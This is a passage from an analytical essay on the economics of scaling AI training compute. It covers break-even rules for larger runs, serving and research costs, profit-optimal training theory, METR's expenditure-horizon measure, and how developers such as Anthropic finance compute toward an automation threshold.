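Each further OOM multiplies the cost by 10 and the value by *m*, so it multiplies *R* by *m*/10. If *m* is below 10, *R* shrinks with each OOM and the developer eventually stops scaling.

For example, suppose *m* is 2 and a $1 billion run earned $20 billion, so *R* is 20. A $10 billion run would earn $40 billion, which is $20 billion more for an extra $9 billion. A $100 billion run would earn $80 billion, which is only $40 billion more for an extra $90 billion. The developer should stop after one OOM, even though the $10 billion model would earn four times what it cost to train.

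The table compares the number of OOMs worth paying for, starting from *R* = 20, with the distance to the 20% threshold from the 2026 revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The last column gives the starting *R* at which every step to the threshold would be worth paying for.

| Multiplier *m* | OOMs that pay from *R* = 20 | OOMs to the 20% threshold | Starting *R* needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
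| 2 | 1 | 6.3 | 140,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.9 | 170 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.7 | 9 |
| 9 | 28 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

At *m* = 10, *R* never shrinks, so a developer whose models earn more than they cost would never have a reason to stop scaling. A low multiplier both raises the compute threshold for transformative AI and makes developers stop scaling sooner.

### Chips, serving costs and research

Chips get cheaper while developers scale up. If training compute grows fivefold a year, one OOM takes about 1.4 years, by the end of which a dollar buys 1.77 times as much compute at Epoch AI's rate of improvement. The right-hand side of the rule then falls from 9 to about 5.1, and each step multiplies *R* by *m*/5.65 instead of *m*/10. Starting from *R* = 20, two OOMs are now worth paying for at *m* = 2, four at *m* = 3 and 23 at *m* = 5. The four OOMs at *m* = 3 are just enough to reach the threshold.

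The cost of serving customers, however, rises with use. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Larger models also cost more per token. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) assumes that the compute for each token is proportional to the number of parameters, and that developers scale parameters and training data together. Under these assumptions, ten times the training compute means about 3.2 times as many parameters and about 3.2 times the cost per token.

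Suppose a model earns $10 billion and costs $3 billion to serve, so the developer captures $7 billion. A model trained with ten times the compute triples revenue to $30 billion, but each token costs about 3.2 times as much to serve. If customers pay three times as much for the same number of tokens, serving costs rise to $9.5 billion and the developer captures $20.5 billion. If they instead buy three times as many tokens at the old price, serving costs rise to $28.5 billion and the developer captures only $1.5 billion. In that case the developer would have done better with the smaller model. Better chips and algorithms limit the rise in serving costs, and developers can also train a cheaper model on the larger one's outputs.

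Research also adds to the cost. OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024. If the rest has to grow in proportion, an *R* of 20 measured against the final run falls to 2 when all of that compute is counted, and at fixed prices another OOM isn't worth paying for even at *m* = 5.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of *R* on this broader basis. According to PYMNTS, the company earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The figure doesn't separate serving from research. If serving took between 30% and 70% of the compute, *R* was between 2.0 and 3.3. With falling chip prices, the next OOM then pays if *m* is above roughly 2.5 to 3.5. The multiplier of 9 from the revenue data is well above that range, while the multiplier of 3, which allows for adoption, is close to break-even.

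One quarter's figures probably understate *R*, because research brings in money later, when revenue is higher. If Anthropic's sales double by the time it sells the models it is now developing, *R* doubles too, and a multiplier of about 1.8 to 2.3 is enough. The next OOM therefore looks worth paying for under most assumptions. The case for the two or three after it is much weaker unless *m* is well above 3.

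### Paying for steps that lose money

A developer may sensibly take a step that fails the rule if it expects *m* to rise later. At a fixed price, *k* OOMs are worth paying for if (*M* − 1) × *R* exceeds 10ᵏ − 1, where *M* is the product of the multipliers for those OOMs.

Suppose a $1 billion run earns $10 billion, the next OOM multiplies earnings by 1.5, and the one after that multiplies them by 8. The first step costs an extra $9 billion and adds $5 billion, so it loses $4 billion. The second costs an extra $90 billion and adds $105 billion, so it gains $15 billion. Together they gain $11 billion, but a developer that looked only one step ahead would not take the first step.

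The developer doesn't need to be sure of the second multiplier. If sales of the first larger model would show whether the next multiplier is 8 or only 1.5, the developer can accept the $4 billion loss to find out, and stop if it is 1.5. This is worth doing if the probability of a multiplier of 8 is above 4/15, or about 27%.

Davidson's footnote could affect spending in this way before anyone has evidence for it. Altman's argument for continued investment depends on the same expectation, since a constant multiplier below 10 eventually stops justifying larger runs unless something else improves. If the expectation is wrong, investors will have paid for compute that never earns back its cost.

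Competition gives developers another reason to take a step that would lose money for a monopolist. If a rival's larger model would win all of a developer's customers, keeping up is worth *m* times the developer's current value, instead of (*m* − 1) times. With *R* = 5 and *m* = 2, the larger run is worth 5 to a monopolist and 10 to the competing developer, and it costs 9. The industry as a whole can then spend more than the added value justifies, which brings a threshold closer for as long as investors accept the losses.

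### Profit-optimal training

Hao (Boston University) and Merrill (Allen Institute for AI) work out how much a profit-maximising company would spend on training. The company is a monopolist that chooses the size of its model and the amount of training data. Each customer starts paying once the model reaches some minimum quality, so a better model attracts more customers and sells at a higher price.

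The result depends mostly on γ (gamma), which describes how quickly the supply of new customers runs out as quality improves. The price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality at γ = −1, but only with the logarithm of quality at γ = 0. The theory excludes values below −1, although Hao and Merrill say someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might choose one.

Quality grows slowly with compute, roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.3, so one OOM of training compute raises quality by a factor of 1.4. At γ = −1, the most optimistic case in the theory, customers pay about 1.4 times as much per token and buy about 1.4 times as many tokens. Revenue therefore doubles, which is the same multiplier as in Davidson's extrapolation.

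Hao and Merrill distinguish two situations. In the first, a company is compute-bound, meaning it can get all the data it wants and is limited only by the cost of training and serving. Each year, cheaper chips and better algorithms make larger runs worthwhile for it. By the break-even rule, a multiplier of 2 would justify only an order of magnitude or two. But for a compute-bound company, better algorithms also raise the revenue from a run of any given size, which pushes *R* back up.

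Using Epoch AI's trends, Hao and Merrill calculate that optimal training expenditure grows by at most 4.1-fold a year at γ = 0 and 7.6-fold at γ = −1, while actual training compute grows fivefold a year. They conclude that developers are scaling too fast if γ = 0, and that the current pace is optimal if γ ≈ −0.77, where returns to quality barely diminish.

This comparison mixes units, because the limits apply to dollars and the fivefold figure is for FLOP. The cost of frontier runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year, which is below both limits. The limits are also only upper bounds. Solving the company's problem directly for large models gives optimal spending growth of about 5.5-fold a year at γ = −1 and almost none at γ = 0. Growth of 3.5-fold is optimal at γ ≈ −0.8, so their conclusion still holds after both corrections. The corresponding revenue multiplier is about 1.7 per OOM.

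The units matter more if chips stop improving. Hao and Merrill put the ceiling in that case at 4.7-fold growth a year for γ = −1 and conclude that current growth would be too fast. But current growth measured in dollars is below that ceiling, so stalled chips alone wouldn't make it unprofitable in the most optimistic case.

A data-bound company has a fixed amount of training data, so its best model size depends on the data and not on the price of compute. Cheaper chips would reduce its bill, but it would not pay for another OOM at any price. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forecast, estimates that a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP could need about 1,400 trillion tokens for some model designs, while the largest datasets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat data several times with little loss, but probably not 35 times. Reinforcement learning eases the data limit because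 models generate their own attempts at problems, though somebody still has to supply the problems and a way to check the answers.

The theory leaves out competitors and the possibility that better models speed up research on chips and algorithms. Both would push spending higher.

### How much of a task buyers automate

The developer's revenue depends on how much work customers choose to hand over. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that it is often cheapest to automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person, even when AI could do all of it.

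Their reason is that each extra unit of data, training or model size improves a model by less than the one before, so going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost far more than reaching good accuracy. The labour saved doesn't rise in proportion to that cost.

Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year on checking photographs for defects. The costs and savings here are invented.

| Accuracy | Yearly cost of the AI | Labour saved | Net saving for one firm | Net saving if ten firms share the cost |
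|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $59,000 |
| 95% | $30,000 | $75,000 | $45,000 | $72,000 |
| 99% | $100,000 | $95,000 | −$5,000 | $85,000 |

A single firm should stop at 90% and have its staff handle the photographs the AI is unsure about. Ten firms sharing one system should pay for 99%.

Li and colleagues estimated these quantities for computer vision, where researchers have good data on how accuracy grows with training. They identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations that involve looking at things, and asked 3,778 workers and experts how accurate a system would have to be. If each firm builds its own system, the work worth automating accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises substantially if one provider serves the whole economy.

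Large language models are closer to the second case, since a developer trains one model and sells it to everyone. The 11% is therefore a poor guide to them. But customers still pay to adapt a model to their own work and to check its output, and those costs are harder to share. If customers stop at 90% while the developer pays for 99%, the developer captures little of the value of its last OOM.

Partial automation of jobs can be enough to reach the 20% threshold. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson counts the smallest subtasks, so a firm that automates half of a job has fully automated some of that job's subtasks. But a task doesn't count if AI can do it only at a higher cost than a person.

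### The budget at which people beat agents

Davidson expected AI to be cheaper than people at nearly any task it could do, though he acknowledged that it might at first be expensive on some tasks. When he wrote, renting a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second cost $1 an hour, so running a model at the brain's estimated rate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second would cost about $10 an hour.

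In July 2026, METR proposed testing this with an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it, because agents find the easy improvements cheaply and then run out, while people keep finding more.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. Two leading contestants told METR that six of their improvements had taken them about 140 hours and saved 9.8% in total. From this and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind other entries, METR estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400,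 which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR then gave six agents up to $10,000 each, including experiment costs, to improve on the record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR reran their programs. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, and its final program was about 1.5% faster. People would have charged about $3,750 for that improvement, so a full $10,000 agent run cost more than 2.5 times as much.

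The ratio of AI cost to human cost therefore depends on how much improvement the buyer wants, and it also depends heavily on METR's estimate of what people cost. If a 1% improvement cost $1,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR also counted the cost of the agents' experiments, which was 70% to 90% of the agents' total cost, but not the much smaller amount that contestants spent on computing. A better setup would make the agents cheaper, though METR doubts that it would raise their best result much.

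The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain was good enough to accept. Many of the agent's changes were small adjustments to settings that wouldn't help with other models. Even the longest horizon is far smaller than the roughly $250,000 of work that people had put into the contest.

A buyer's demand for this kind of work could jump as models improve. While agents run out of ideas sooner than people, a better model only raises the budget up to which agents are better value. If agents' returns stopped diminishing faster than people's, people would not become better value at any budget, and the buyer would give all the work to AI. METR notes that many definitions would count this as automated AI research if it held across the field. METR hasn't published horizons against training compute, so nobody can say how many orders of magnitude away this point is.

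### Investors and the "wake-up"

Developers pay for large runs before they sell anything, so investors have to believe in the returns first. The Full Takeoff Model represents this with a "wake-up", when people see AI's economic potential and start investing more (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*). Davidson assumes this happens once AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. On his curve, that point is about 1.3 orders of magnitude below the 20% threshold.

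After the wake-up, he expects spending on the largest run to grow about 2.6-fold a year. Most of this growth comes from using a larger share of the world's chips for a single run. He thinks that share could reach about 10%, after which spending would grow only as fast as chip production, roughly 1.25-fold a year. He caps worldwide spending on compute at 10% of world output.

Investors increased their spending much earlier than this, while AI revenue was still a tiny fraction of $3 trillion a year. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1% of world output. Davidson points out that early scaling leaves less room to scale later. Spending could still grow about twelvefold before reaching his cap, but the remaining room would be many times larger if investors had waited.

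### Can developers borrow enough?

Anthropic's finances changed quickly in 2026. Epoch AI cites an "optimistic" projection from December 2025 in which the company would lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion, its second consecutive adjusted profit. PYMNTS also reports that its growth had slowed to 45%. The company had committed at least $518 billion to infrastructure, according to the same report, against a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028.

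Those commitments are more than six times the company's annualised revenue at the end of October. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, so the commitments equal about 13 years of spending at that rate. They make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly equal to its annualised revenue in November.

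AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes. If they buy too much, their margins fall, and if they buy too little, they lose customers.

So far, lenders have taken part of this risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $50 billion programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years, and lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Anthropic didn't need to have the cash, because its future payments secured the loans.

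Broadcom, which benefits from sales of the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the first loan if Anthropic stops paying. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it didn't, although the unbacked debt is also repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

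Executives from three smaller cloud companies took the opposite view on a panel hosted by The Information, that capital is the main bottleneck. Both views can be right. Anthropic could borrow cheaply because Broadcom and Google backed it, but a smaller company may have no such backer. Even the largest companies are reaching the limits of their own cash. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

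The backing also concentrates the risk, because if AI revenue stalled, Anthropic might miss payments just as Broadcom and Google were losing sales of their own. Lenders will finance a five-year lease only if they expect returns within about five years, so a developer would struggle to borrow against a multiplier that it expects to rise in the 2030s.

### What the threshold would cost

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $105 million on rented H100 chips. At that price, the largest runs of 2026, at about 10²⁷ FLOP, would cost about $1 billion each. The table uses the same price to convert the thresholds calculated from 2026 revenue into dollars. Its last column shows how long after 2028 each threshold would be reached if spending stops rising then and runs grow only because chips get cheaper.

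| Multiplier *m* | 20% threshold (FLOP) | Cost of the run at 2026 prices | Wait after 2028 if spending stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.7 × 10²⁸ | $39 billion | 2 years |
| 9 | 9.4 × 10²⁸ | $99 billion | 5 years |
| 5 | 4.9 × 10²⁹ | $510 billion | 10 years |
| 3 | 8.8 × 10³⁰ | $9 trillion | 18 years |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10³³ | $1,900 trillion | 34 years |

Davidson caps spending on all compute at 10% of world output and spending on one run at 10% of that, which allows a single run of about $1.2 trillion. At 2026 prices, this is enough to reach the threshold for *m* = 5 but not for *m* = 3. The run for *m* = 2 would cost 16 times annual world output. These costs are for final runs only, and research could make the total several times higher.

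The last column uses the growth rate from *Slowdown After 2028*, which argues that the current pace can't continue unless funding keeps growing. The compute in frontier training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026, mostly because of higher spending. The systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. To keep up this pace, they would have to cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The forecast treats $770 billion as unaffordable unless AI has become far more valuable by then. If funding stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, at about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

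Commenters on the forecast thought this was too pessimistic. One expected chip production to keep expanding, which would give growth of about 1.56-fold a year. Others noted that chipmakers would probably cut their large profit margins if demand weakened. The reply was that such a cut would happen only once and would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

The waits in the table are also overestimates if algorithms keep improving, though algorithmic progress would probably slow once developers had less new compute for experiments.

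MIT FutureTech projects that, on current trends, spending on training frontier models would exceed world output by 2040, so it has to slow unless AI speeds up economic growth enough to pay for it. If each larger model earns too little, developers would have to wait decades for hardware to improve. As a precedent, Epoch AI cites spending on computing infrastructure, which rose to about 1% of US output by 2000, then fell as the market became saturated, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this if it can replace workers, since businesses could then spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages, about 100 times what they spend on compute today.

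*GATE* includes the same feedback, in which economic growth pays for more investment in AI. This works only if each step earns enough to fund the next. Suppose forecasters knew for certain that AI could do a fifth of cognitive work after a run of 8.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and that every OOM before it would triple AI's value. If chips kept getting cheaper at the recent rate, a developer starting from *R* = 3 and following the break-even rule would take one more step and then stop almost three OOMs short of that run. Even with the threshold known, the date of reaching it would depend on how fast chips improved.
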